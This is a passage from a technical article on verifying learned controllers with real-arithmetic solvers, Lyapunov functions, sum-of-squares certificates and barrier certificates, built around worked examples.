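Suppose NLSAT first tries x = 0. The circle condition then requires y to be between −1 and 1, while the line condition requires y ≥ 1.5. NLSAT projects only these two conflicting constraints and finds that they conflict for every x between −1 and 1. It records a clause that excludes the whole interval, much as the ReLU solvers record clauses about phases. Next it might try x = 2. No value of y satisfies the circle condition there, so projecting that condition alone excludes every x above 1. NLSAT then needs three more guesses to finish the proof.

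The saving is clearer when we add a constraint to the query that is irrelevant to the conflict, such as xy ≤ 5. NLSAT's refutation doesn't change, but a full CAD grows from 23 cells to 49 because the new curve crosses most of the vertical lines and adds a breakpoint at x = 0.

cvc5 uses a related method, cylindrical algebraic coverings, which Erika Ábrahám, James Davenport, Matthew England and Gereon Kremer introduced in *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (2020). At x = 0, the line condition excludes every y below 1.5 and the circle condition excludes every y above 1. Together these two intervals cover the whole y-axis, so no y works. The covering remains valid as long as the top of the circle exists and lies below the line, which again holds for −1 < x < 1. The solver collects such intervals until they cover the x-axis too.

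The circle condition also excludes every y below −1, but the proof at x = 0 doesn't need that interval. Each unnecessary interval the solver keeps adds polynomials to the next projection, which can shrink the region the solver can exclude. *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (2026) treats choosing which intervals to keep as a set covering problem. *Exploiting Strict Constraints in the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering* (2023) avoids checking some single points. If every inequality in our query were strict, any solution at x = 1 would have other solutions close by on either side, so a solver that had excluded the neighbouring intervals could skip x = 1.

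The covering method originally handled only a list of constraints that must all hold. Nalbach and Kremer (2024) extended it to formulas with "or", "for all" and "there exists" in *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers*. This helps with questions such as whether some controller setting is safe in all states.

### Trying something cheaper first

Even a single cell can take a long time to construct, so solvers normally try weaker methods first. If the query contains equations, a Gröbner basis may show that they contradict one another, and then the inequalities don't matter.

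Incremental linearisation relies on linear programming. It replaces each product with a new variable and adds facts about the product only when the linear solver gives that variable a value that doesn't equal the product. In the circle query, u replaces x² and v replaces y², so the conditions become u + v ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 1.5.

1. The linear solver proposes x = 1.5, y = 0, u = 0, v = 0. But x² is 2.25, not 0.
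2. The program adds the tangent to the parabola at 1.5, u ≥ 3x − 2.25, which holds for every x and rules out the proposal.
3. The linear solver now proposes x = y = 0.75 with u = v = 0. This is wrong too, so the program adds the tangents at 0.75, u ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625 and v ≥ 1.5y − 0.5625.
4. Adding the last two gives u + v ≥ 1.5(x + y) − 1.125 ≥ 1.125, which contradicts u + v ≤ 1.

Three tangents were enough for the proof, without any projection. A tangent at a is the inequality (x − a)² ≥ 0, so the proof is also a small sum-of-squares certificate.

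The method has trouble when a solution exists but is irrational. For x² = 2, the linear solver can only produce rational values of x, none of which satisfies the equation, so the program can keep adding tangents forever. Solvers therefore keep CAD-style methods as a fallback.

### The SC-square community

Researchers in satisfiability checking and symbolic computation worked largely apart for decades on closely related problems. SC-square, named after the initials the two fields share, brings them together. *Improving SAT Solvers on Orthogonal Latin Square Problems* (2026) describes satisfiability checking as good at general search and learning, and symbolic computation as good at exploiting mathematical structure. Coverings came out of this collaboration, with Davenport and England from computer algebra and Ábrahám and Kremer from SMT. Computer algebra has also adopted ideas from SMT, as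 in an SMT solver for non-linear real arithmetic that runs inside the algebra system Maple.

The community's workshop was in its eleventh year in 2026. Much of the work listed in the Latin-square paper is well outside real arithmetic, such as enumerating graphs, factorising integers when some bits of the factors are known, and searching for hash function collisions. These successes show that the combination is useful, but they are weak evidence of how well a solver will handle a controller with twenty real variables.

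### Solutions up to a tolerance

None of these exact methods covers tanh, sine or the exponential function in general. The solver dReal does, in return for a weaker kind of "yes". Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, set out the bargain. The user supplies a formula and a small positive number δ, and the solver must return one of two answers:

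- the formula has no solution, or
- a loosened version of the formula, with every constraint relaxed by δ, has a solution.

The first answer is exact, but the second may be spurious because a point that satisfies the loosened formula need not satisfy the original. If both answers are true, the solver may return either.

dReal works with boxes, meaning one interval per variable. It shrinks the box by using each constraint in turn and splits it in two when shrinking stalls. On the circle query it can start with x and y both between −1 and 1.

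1. Since y ≤ 1, the line condition gives x ≥ 0.5. By symmetry, y ≥ 0.5.
2. The circle condition then gives y² ≤ 0.75, so both variables are at most 0.867.
3. The line condition raises the lower bounds to 0.633, and the circle condition cuts the upper bounds to 0.775.
4. Another round puts the lower bounds at 0.725 and the upper bounds at 0.689. The box is empty.

Every bound here rounds in the safe direction, so this is a proof about real numbers, just like the one from CAD.

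The two methods can correctly return different answers. With δ = 0.1, the loosened query is x² + y² ≤ 1.1 and x + y ≥ 1.4, and x = y = 0.7 satisfies it. A δ-complete solver could correctly return that point even though its sum, 1.4, is below the original bound of 1.5. Running the classifier on the point will show that the label doesn't change. For any δ below 0.05, the loosened query has no solution either, so the solver must answer "no solution".

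The same procedure works for tanh with almost no extra work. Because tanh is always increasing, tanh(x) lies between 0.46 and 0.77 when x is between 0.5 and 1, and the solver can use that bound to shrink boxes as it did with squares. Sine is similar, except that the solver must also check for turning points inside the interval.

Reducing δ doesn't help when a true claim has no margin. For x between 0 and 1, tanh(x) never exceeds x, but the two are equal at x = 0. A query for a point with tanh(x) > x has no solution, yet x = 0 satisfies the loosened version for every positive δ. The solver may therefore return a spurious answer however small δ is, and the user can't tell from that answer whether the claim is false or just tight. In practice, one would try to prove a slightly weaker claim, or exclude a small region around zero and handle that region by hand.

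Gao and colleagues proved that such procedures exist whenever every variable has a bounded range. The problem is in NP, under mild assumptions, for functions that a computer can approximate in polynomial time, including sine and exponentials on a bounded range. Their companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), covers formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists" over bounded ranges. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) gives working algorithms for some of these formulas. The algorithms alternate between proposing values and searching for counterexamples to them.

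According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces logical proofs of its answers that an interactive theorem prover can check.

### Can anyone decide exponentials exactly?

Tarski asked whether real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable. Isac and colleagues proved this question equivalent to verifying networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithm. Sigmoid can express the exponential, since eˣ = s/(1 − s) when s is the sigmoid of x. A network's layers otherwise lack multiplication, but the logarithm lets them express it because ln(xy) = ln(x) + ln(y) turns a product into a sum.

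Approximation alone cannot decide such formulas because they can contain exact equalities. Evaluating an expression with exponentials to more and more digits will eventually show that its value is nonzero if it is, but can never prove that the value is exactly zero.

Schanuel's conjecture would fill this gap. For real numbers, it says that if n numbers satisfy no non-trivial linear relation with rational coefficients, then at least n of the 2n numbers made up of them and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that no non-trivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates them. This would exclude most accidental equalities between exponentials. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if the conjecture is true. They also showed that decidability is equivalent to a weak form of the conjecture, so settling the verification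 question for these networks would also mean proving or refuting a deep statement in number theory.

In 2026, Berarducci and Gallinaro found a new way to prove the conditional result. Assuming Schanuel's conjecture, they proved that a short, explicit scheme of axioms determines the truth of every statement about real numbers and exponentials. An algorithm could then decide any such statement by listing all proofs from the axioms until it reached a proof of the statement or its negation. This search would always finish, but it would be impractical for verifying a network.

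The decidability of the reals with exponentials is still an open problem, after a year in which AI systems solved many famous ones. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) describes it as a conjecture. D'Aquino and Eterović still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026).

There are partial results for both decidability and undecidability. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verifying sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer is decidable under mild assumptions about their parameters. Isac and colleagues cite a result that the theory of the reals becomes undecidable once formulas may contain exponentials, sine and the constants π and log 2. Sine causes the problem because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas can express equations over whole numbers, which no algorithm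 can solve in general.

The theory gives little reason to think that Tarski's question matters much for a practical verifier. δ-decision procedures can verify claims that hold with some margin on a bounded region, whatever the answer.

### How many variables are too many?

For polynomials, the obstacle is time. Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that removing quantifiers over the reals takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and this is also true of cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD). CAD can take this long because each projection can increase the number and degree of the polynomials. Projecting m polynomials produces up to m discriminants and m(m − 1)/2 resultants, and the degree can rise from d to d². The table shows this growth for five quadratic polynomials, projected until one variable is left.

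| Variables at the start | Polynomials at the end | Highest possible degree | Most breakpoints on the last axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 3 | 120 | 16 | 1,920 |
| 4 | 7,260 | 256 | about 1.9 million |
| 5 | about 26 million | 65,536 | about 1.7 trillion |

These are theoretical upper limits, and real queries usually fall well below them because many of the polynomials factorise or have no real roots. Still, the limits suggest that a full CAD becomes impractical at around five variables unless the problem has helpful structure. Timings by Kera and colleagues show that Gröbner basis computation, a different algorithm with a similar worst case, also becomes difficult at that size.

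Most verification queries ask only whether a solution exists, which is in theory an easier problem. Its complexity lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A result in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) places even sentences with a "there exists" followed by a "for all" in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE. Neither result has yet led to a faster algorithm for SMT solvers.

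NLSAT and coverings can go well beyond five variables when a few conflicts settle the query, so the number of variables is only a rough guide. Consider the conditions

x₁² + … + x₂₀² < 1 and x₁ · x₂ · … · x₂₀ > 1

A full cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) in twenty variables is infeasible. But the first condition puts every variable between −1 and 1, so the product can't exceed 1, and an interval solver finishes in one pass.

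An encoding with one variable per neuron gives an ACAS Xu network at least 300 variables, and its trained weights have little structure that computer algebra can exploit. It helps to have the linear solver first fix each neuron's phase (active or inactive), because the algebra then has to handle only the five inputs.

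## Proving that a learned controller is stable

A learned controller takes the machine's state as input, and a few numbers are often enough to describe that state, so control suits algebraic methods better than image classification does. Engineers most often want to prove stability, meaning that a machine starting near its target state stays near it and eventually settles there. Simulation can't prove this, because each run follows one trajectory for a limited time. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who introduced the method in 1892.

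### The Lyapunov conditions

Choose coordinates so that the target state is x = 0, and suppose that the machine stays there once it arrives, which makes x = 0 an equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, much as energy does. On some region D around the equilibrium, it must satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 for every other x in D

Here V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves. If the plant and controller together obey ẋ = f(x), then V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x), which can be computed without solving the equations of motion. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the last condition becomes V(x⁺) < V(x), where x⁺ is the next state.

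The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine converges to the equilibrium. D may include states outside this region, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still falling, and the conditions only cover states in D. The remedy is to find a bounded set {x : V(x) ≤ c} that lies inside D. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c, so the whole set belongs to the region of attraction.

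Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, show what can go wrong without this step. The system x⁺ = 2x is unstable because the state doubles at every step. Let V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5, and let D be the interval |x| ≤ ½. V is never negative, and V(x) − V(2x) = 4.8x² − 3x⁴, which is positive everywhere in D except at 0. V falls because it has a local maximum at 0 and the state is moving away from 0. A search that requires only a nonnegative, falling V will accept this function. Requiring a set {V ≤ c} that contains 0 and lies inside D rules it out, because V(0) = 3.2 and the set where V ≤ 3.2 extends to |x| = 2.83, far outside D.

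### One controller, two proofs

The plant ẋ = x + u moves away from 0 if u = 0. Suppose that training has produced the controller u = −2x + x³, so the closed loop is ẋ = −x + x³. With V = x²,

V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²)

The factorization −V̇ = 2x²(1 − x²) is a sum-of-squares (SOS) certificate that V never rises for |x| ≤ 1, because 2x² is a square and 1 − x² ≥ 0 on that interval. V̇ is zero only at x = 0 and at x = ±1, which are two more equilibria, so the region of attraction is exactly −1 < x < 1.

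An SMT solver checks the negated claim by searching for a nonzero x with |x| ≤ r and V̇ ≥ 0. For any r below 1, such as 0.9, it finds none, which proves the claim. For r = 1, it can return x = 1.

Both proofs started with a known V, but an SOS program can also find V. If V = ax² + bx⁴ with a and b unknown, then −V̇ = (2ax + 4bx³)(x − x³), which is linear in a and b. The unknown coefficients of the multipliers also appear linearly, so the search is one convex semidefinite program (SDP). This works only when the controller is fixed. If the controller is u = −kx + mx³ with k and m also unknown, products such as ak appear and the problem is no longer convex.

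An SMT solver or a branch-and-bound verifier normally checks a candidate Lyapunov function V that another method has produced. The advantage is that V can be almost any function, including another neural network.

### The hole around the equilibrium

Close to the equilibrium, V̇ is negative but tiny, about −2 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 0.0001. An exact solver can handle this, but a δ-decision solver such as dReal may return any point where V̇ ≥ −δ as a counterexample. With δ = 0.001, that includes every x within 0.022 of zero. Bound propagation has a similar problem. V̇ is 0 at the equilibrium, so no valid upper bound on a box containing that point can be negative. Splitting the box doesn't help, because one piece always contains the equilibrium.

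Numerical verifiers therefore cut out a small hole around the equilibrium. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues explain that two conditions on levels c₁ < c₂ then ensure that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The first is that V̇ ≤ −κV, for some κ > 0, wherever V is between c₁ and c₂. The second is that the state never leaves the box through the parts of its walls where V ≤ c₂. In the example, with a hole of radius 0.03, V̇ ≤ −0.38V holds for |x| between 0.03 and 0.9, so V falls from 0.81 to 0.0009 within 18 units of time. This does not prove that the state converges to 0.

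Their sample code for discrete-time systems uses a tolerance instead of excluding a small region around the origin. It checks that V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶, which guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵.

Linearisation can cover the hole around the equilibrium. Near 0, the linear part of ẋ = −x + x³ dominates, and at x = 0.03 the cubic term is less than 0.1% of the linear one. In general, an engineer computes the derivatives of the closed loop at the equilibrium, finds a quadratic Lyapunov function for the resulting linear system, and bounds the neglected terms on a small ball. This proves a region of attraction, and if the hole lies inside it, the two proofs together cover the whole domain. The method requires the closed loop to be smooth at the equilibrium. A ReLU controller is linear there unless one of its neurons switches exactly at 0, which happens in any network without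 bias terms.

The hole matters less when outside forces disturb the machine. Suppose the example becomes ẋ = −x + x³ + w, where w can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. V is then certain to fall only when |x| is between about 0.101 and 0.945. The state need not converge to 0, and the most one can prove is that it ends up within about 0.101 of 0. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) aims to prove this kind of property, known as ultimate boundedness, using conditions that exclude a ball around the equilibrium from the start.

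In principle, an SOS certificate doesn't need to exclude a small region around the equilibrium, because factors such as 2x² are exactly zero there. But the SDP solver returns rounded numbers. For one system that Detailleur and colleagues report as globally stable, the printed V contains linear terms with coefficients of about 10⁻⁷. These coefficients would have to be exactly zero for V to have its minimum at the equilibrium.

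### Searching for V when the controller has ReLUs

The polynomial encoding of ReLU lets the same algebra handle a neural controller. Take the plant ẋ = x + u again, now with

u = −3·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x)

As in the running example, let p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x), d = p − x and e = q + x. All four are nonnegative, with pd = 0 and qe = 0, so px = p² and qx = −q². With V = x²,

1. V̇ = 2x(x − 3p + 2q) = 2x² − 6p² − 4q².
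2. Expanding de gives pq + p² + q² − x², so x² = p² + q² + pq − de.
3. Substituting this into step 1 gives −V̇ = 3p² + q² + (p − q)² + 2de.

Every term on the right is nonnegative, and all of them are zero only at x = 0. The controller therefore stabilises the plant from every starting state, and the proof does not need separate cases for x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.

Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, turns this into a general method for polynomial plants in discrete time. V can depend on the outputs of the hidden neurons as well as on the state, which allows it to follow a different polynomial in each linear region of the network. The SDP looks for a V that is never negative and satisfies

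V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −|x|²

along every step. Adding up these inequalities over a whole trajectory shows that the sum of all the |x|² is at most the starting value of V. A sum of infinitely many nonnegative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the state converges. This argument needs the inequality to hold everywhere, which is why it does not rescue x⁺ = 2x, where V falls only near the equilibrium.

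Korda tested the method on a MacBook Air, using random linear plants with random ReLU controllers. The table gives the solver's running time in seconds for networks with one hidden layer.

| States | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 3.85 | 59.04 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 10.95 | 31.77 | over 2 hours to set up |
| 30 | 1.38 | 15.41 | 59.42 | over 2 hours to set up |
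| 50 | 45.77 | over 2 hours to set up | over 2 hours to set up | over 2 hours to set up |

With ten states and 20 neurons per layer, a 30-layer network took 16.2 seconds. These times exclude translating the problem into an SDP, which sometimes took longer than solving it. Quadratic polynomials were enough to certify every stable system tested, and the SDP had no solution for any unstable one. These results are surprisingly good, but linear plants are the easiest kind, and Korda generated the stable systems with a particular method.

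### Why no program can always decide stability

The same paper proves that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers, so no algorithm can give the right answer for all of them. The proof starts from systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where D is a matrix and sat cuts every coordinate off at −1 and 1. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues had proved in 2001 that stability is undecidable for these systems. A ReLU network can compute the cut-off exactly:

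sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

An algorithm that decides stability for ReLU controllers would therefore also decide it for the saturated systems, which is impossible. A question about a single pass through a ReLU network is only NP-complete. Stability is much harder because the output is fed back into the input indefinitely.

It follows that nobody can compute, from the plant and the weights, a degree at which the SOS search is sure to succeed if the system is stable. A stable system may need a very high degree or have no certificate of this form. For example, some stable continuous-time polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

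Korda also proves that a system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on any bounded region if it has a twice-differentiable function W that satisfies W(x) ≥ |x|² and falls by at least |x|² at each step. Systems that converge exponentially fast nearly meet this condition, although Korda could not prove that they always do.

### Certifying a region of attraction

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, work directly in continuous time. One system they test is the Duffing oscillator, a spring whose restoring force includes a cubic term, with a controller that has two layers of two ReLUs. Using a Lyapunov function V of degree four, they proved that the system is stable from every starting state. When they replaced the cubic term with a linear enclosure, they could prove stability only within a circle of radius 0.2. The discrete-time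 version was too large to solve. The test favours the method, though, because the oscillator is stable even without a controller.

The test on a three-state plant is more convincing because that plant does need its controller. The controller had five layers of five tanh neurons, and a quadratic V gave a region of attraction close to the one found by exhaustive simulation. A network of the same size controlled an inverted pendulum for angles up to 0.3 radians, and the certified region was much larger than an earlier method's. Within a smaller region, the proof still held for pendulum lengths of 0.5 ± 0.3 m. The paper gives no running times.

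Networks with tanh are harder to certify because the polynomial enclosure allows several outputs for the same state. V must then decrease along every trajectory the enclosure allows, including those the real controller never produces. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* avoids this by replacing tanh with a function that polynomial constraints can describe exactly.

Finding a large region of attraction is also harder than finding a V. If the region's shape is unknown, its coefficients multiply the unknown multipliers and the problem is no longer convex. Detailleur and colleagues therefore alternate between enlarging a region of fixed shape as far as the proof allows and changing the shape with some of the multipliers fixed. They start from a small ellipse obtained from the linearised system, and neither step can shrink the certified region.

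The test used a two-state plant whose second state grows by 5% per step, while the controller can push it by at most 0.1 per step. Once that state's magnitude reaches 2, it can never fall below 2 again, so no controller can stabilise the plant from every starting state. The network had two layers of five ReLUs, plus two more ReLUs to limit the output. It had learned from 62,500 examples to imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

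After training, the last layer had to be adjusted to make x = 0 an equilibrium, because a trained network's output there is rarely exactly right. The search stopped after seven rounds. The certified region was smaller than the set of states that the original controller can handle, but also included some states outside that set. There are no running times for this method either.

### Controllers made of fractions

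Another option is to design the network to suit the algebra. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, replaced tanh in a pendulum controller with

y = 4x/(x² + 4)

which the single equation y(x² + 4) = 4x describes exactly. The area of the certified region rose from 0.94 to 58, where the area is measured in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

Part of this gain comes from the exact description, but the controller also changed. The new function is close to tanh for small inputs (0.80 against 0.76 at x = 1), but it peaks at x = 2 and falls to 0.38 by x = 10, where tanh is almost 1.

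They also search for the controller and V together in one convex problem. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, they write the controller as a fraction u = a(x)/b(x) and require that

−V̇ − (a(x) − b(x)u)

be a sum of squares in both x and u. When u is the controller's actual output, the bracket is zero and V cannot rise. Because they fix the bracket's multiplier at 1, the unknown coefficients of V, a and b all enter linearly.

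For ẋ = x + u and V = x², the expression is −2x² − a + (b − 2x)u. It is linear in u, so it can be nonnegative for every u only if b = 2x. Choosing a = −4x² leaves 2x², which is a square, and the controller is u = −4x²/(2x) = −2x. This controller stabilises the plant, but the method also requires that b never be zero, and b is zero at the equilibrium. It is zero there for every V, because b must equal ∇V·g and ∇V is zero at the minimum of V.

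The full method uses layers of such fractions. In a first version, the solver tended to make the denominators very small, so Newton and Papachristodoulou changed the architecture to prevent this. They then obtained controllers for ẋ = x + u, for a three-state plant and for a pendulum, with at most four nodes in each of two layers. Simulated trajectories settled at the equilibrium, but the pendulum controller was discontinuous, and they say its stability needs further analysis. Checking the denominators exactly near the equilibrium would be worthwhile in the other two cases as well.

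### Guessing a function and checking it

If V is itself a neural network, training can produce a candidate and a verifier can check it. In counterexample-guided synthesis, each failed check returns a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions, and the next round of training includes that state. Fossil 2.0, a tool by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, combines this loop with SMT solvers.

To see how the loop works on the small plant, let V = x² and u = −2x + mx³, and suppose we want stability for all |x| ≤ 1.5. Since V̇ = −2x²(1 − mx²), the conditions hold as long as mx² < 1.

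1. With m = 1, the solver returns the counterexample x = 1.2. Training lowers m to 0.6, which fixes the conditions there.
2. The solver now returns x = 1.4. Training lowers m to 0.45.
3. The solver returns x = 1.5. Training lowers m to 0.4.
4. The solver finds no counterexample, and the proof is complete.

The loop is not guaranteed to finish for real networks, since fixing one state can spoil another. Li and colleagues say that the loop typically needs a carefully chosen starting network, and that the final network may still be hard to verify.

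The verifier α,β-CROWN accepts plants and functions that include sines, divisions and tanh. To bound V̇, it adds the steps for calculating ∇V to the network's computation and propagates bounds through both. It works on boxes, but the conditions need to hold only where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and even a valid V often doesn't decrease throughout a box. It therefore has to prove that every state in the box satisfies at least one of V̇ ≤ −κV, V < c₁ or V > c₂. An interface modelled on dReal's lets engineers reuse existing dReal scripts by changing one line.

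The propagated bounds are also differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so training can improve them directly. This "certified training" divides the state space into boxes, penalises the network wherever the bounds fail to prove the condition, and splits boxes that remain unproved. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, it produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

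### Sharper bounds on V̇

Wei and colleagues observe that dReal uses only the ranges of functions, not their derivatives, and does not run on GPUs. The original example, with u = −2x + x³, shows why derivatives help. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic puts u between −1.136 and −0.584, so x + u is between −0.736 and 0.016. Multiplying by 2x gives an upper bound on V̇ of about 0.019, which is too high to prove that V̇ is negative.

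A bound on the slope of V̇ proves the claim on the whole interval without splitting it. At the midpoint, V̇ is −0.375, and its slope is at most 1.888 in absolute value anywhere on the interval. No point is more than 0.1 from the midpoint, so V̇ is at most −0.375 + 0.189 = −0.186 throughout.

Wei and colleagues go further and use bounds on second and third derivatives. To get these, they restrict V and the controller to networks with a preset Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the output can change. This barely restricts V, because a Lyapunov function stays valid when multiplied by a positive constant, so V can be scaled down to meet the limit. The controller can't be rescaled, but they can give it a larger limit. They apply the method to six systems, including a cart balancing a pole and a robot arm, and say that the sharper bounds greatly reduce verification time.

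### Checking V region by region

*Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) uses a ReLU network with one hidden layer as V. The neurons divide the state space into regions on which V is linear, so V is positive throughout a region if it is positive at every corner. ∇V is constant within each region, so only the plant's equations can make V̇ vary there.

V = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a simple case with two linear regions. In the original example, V has slope 1 for x > 0, so V̇ = −x + x³, which is negative up to x = 1. For x < 0 the slope is −1, so V̇ = x − x³, which is negative down to x = −1. V̇ approaches zero at the equilibrium, so this method also needs a hole there.

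The table compares Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of two hours per network. A V with no counterexamples passed all of Hyperlyve's tests.

| Plant | States | Neurons in V | Regions | Counterexamples | Hyperlyve (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ẋᵢ = −xᵢ³ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| ẋᵢ = −xᵢ³ | 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 0 | 115 | 740 |
| Oscillator | 2 | 10 | 55 | 0 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
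| Oscillator | 2 | 10 | 54 | 20 | 1.8 | timeout |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 50 | 14,474 | 3 | 390 | timeout |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 80 | 1,021,050 | 574 | 1,426 | 1,458 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 80 | 876,655 | 0 | 1,519 | timeout |

Hyperlyve was faster every time, but the number of regions limits how well it scales. In the first plant's tests, that number doubled with each added state. None of the plants had a learned controller, and Wayment and colleagues leave controllers and deeper networks to future work.

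α,β-CROWN computes a bound that holds for every state in a box, whereas Hyperlyve looks for the largest V̇ in each region by sampling points and improving them locally. This search is certain to find the maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so a pass from Hyperlyve is strong evidence, but not proof, that V falls everywhere outside the hole.

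## Proving that a system never leaves its safe set

A stable machine can still do damage on the way to its target state. A power grid may briefly exceed a voltage limit before settling at the right voltage, and a drone may hit a wall before it reaches the point where it should hover. Safety is the separate claim that a machine started in certain states never reaches a forbidden one. The usual way to prove this is to find an invariant set, which no trajectory leaves, that contains all the starting states and none of the forbidden ones. A Lyapunov function provides invariant sets, but safety doesn't require the state to converge, so functions that don't prove convergence can also be used.

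### Equations that stay true

Sometimes polynomial division is enough. Consider the system

ẋ = x − y − x(x² + y²), ẏ = x + y − y(x² + y²)

and let p = x² + y² − 1, which is zero on the unit circle. Along any trajectory,

ṗ = 2xẋ + 2yẏ = 2(x² + y²) − 2(x² + y²)² = −2(x² + y²)p

Dividing ṗ by p leaves no remainder and gives the quotient k = −2(x² + y²), so ṗ = kp. The solution is the starting value of p times a positive exponential, so p never changes sign. A trajectory that starts on the circle stays on it, and one that starts inside stays inside. Differential dynamic logic, a proof system for machines described by differential equations, has a rule based on this divisibility test.

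Checking that ṗ is zero wherever p is zero is not enough. If ẋ = 1 and p = x², then ṗ = 2x, which is zero at x = 0, but the state leaves 0 immediately. Dividing 2x by x² leaves the remainder 2x, so the division test correctly fails.

To find a suitable p, a program can leave the coefficients of p and k as unknowns and match terms in ṗ = kp. This gives polynomial equations, which a Gröbner basis can solve if there are few enough unknowns. The method works surprisingly well on a standard benchmark:

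ẋ = y + 2xy, ẏ = −x − y² + 2x², unsafe where x + y² ≤ 0

For this system, the quadratic q = 12y² − 8x² + 10x − 5 satisfies q̇ = −2yq, so the set q ≥ 0 is invariant. In the unsafe region, y² ≤ −x, so q is at most −8x² − 2x − 5, which is negative for every x. Any trajectory that starts with q ≥ 0, such as the one from (0, 1), where q = 7, is therefore safe forever. By contrast, semidefinite methods reportedly need a polynomial of degree 6 or more, which is why *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses this system to show what neural networks can express.

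Semidefinite searches probably miss this proof because they usually fix the multiplier in advance to keep the problem convex, and few people would guess −2y. The proof doesn't settle whether the starting state (1, 0) is safe, because q is −3 there.

### Why a network breaks the equation

Suppose a trained network supplies the cubic terms in the circle example, with small errors e₁ in ẋ and e₂ in ẏ. Then ṗ gains the term 2(xe₁ + ye₂). The rest of ṗ is zero on the circle, so the circle stays invariant only if the error is tangent to it at every point, which training won't achieve. If the network uses tanh, ṗ isn't a polynomial, so the division test doesn't apply. A ReLU network gives a different polynomial in each linear region, and p would have to pass the test in every region the circle crosses.

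An inequality can tolerate the error. Let r be the distance from the origin, and suppose that the error vector is never longer than 0.1. Then

ṙ ≤ r − r³ + 0.1

At r = 1.1 the right-hand side is −0.131, so every trajectory there moves inwards. The disc of radius 1.1 is therefore invariant for any network error within the bound.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function b that generalises this argument. If the plant and controller together obey ẋ = f(x), it must satisfy three conditions for some constant α > 0:

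- b(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state
- b(x) < 0 at every unsafe state
- ḃ(x) ≥ −αb(x) wherever b(x) ≥ 0

The last condition limits how fast b can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as b approaches zero, so the set D = {x : b(x) ≥ 0} is invariant. *Safe Control of Semi-Explicit Differential-Algebraic Systems* (Kazma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a condition of this form to power grids with a fixed generation schedule, where there is no control input to adjust.

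The proof also needs ∇b to be nonzero where b = 0, because otherwise ḃ is zero there however the state moves. For example, if b = −x² and ẋ = 1, D contains only the point x = 0. The last condition holds there because ḃ = 0, but the state leaves D immediately.

For an SMT solver, the last condition becomes a search for a state with b ≥ 0 and ḃ + αb < 0. For a sum-of-squares (SOS) program, it becomes a search for an identity. In the original circle example without the network, b = 1.21 − x² − y² and α = 2 give

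ḃ + 2b = 2(x² + y² − 1)² + 0.42

The right-hand side is always positive, so the disc of radius 1.1 is invariant.

Barrier functions are easier to verify numerically than Lyapunov functions in one respect, because the verifier doesn't have to exclude a neighborhood of the equilibrium. At an equilibrium inside D, ḃ is zero and −αb is negative, so the condition holds with a margin.

### Letting the controller choose

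A control barrier function is a barrier for a plant whose input u is still free. It requires only that, at every state in D, some allowed u satisfies ḃ ≥ −αb. At each moment, a program called a safety filter takes the input chosen by a learned controller and applies to the plant the closest allowed input that satisfies this condition. The proof involves the plant, b and the limits on u, but not the controller, so the controller can be a network of any size and can change after the proof.

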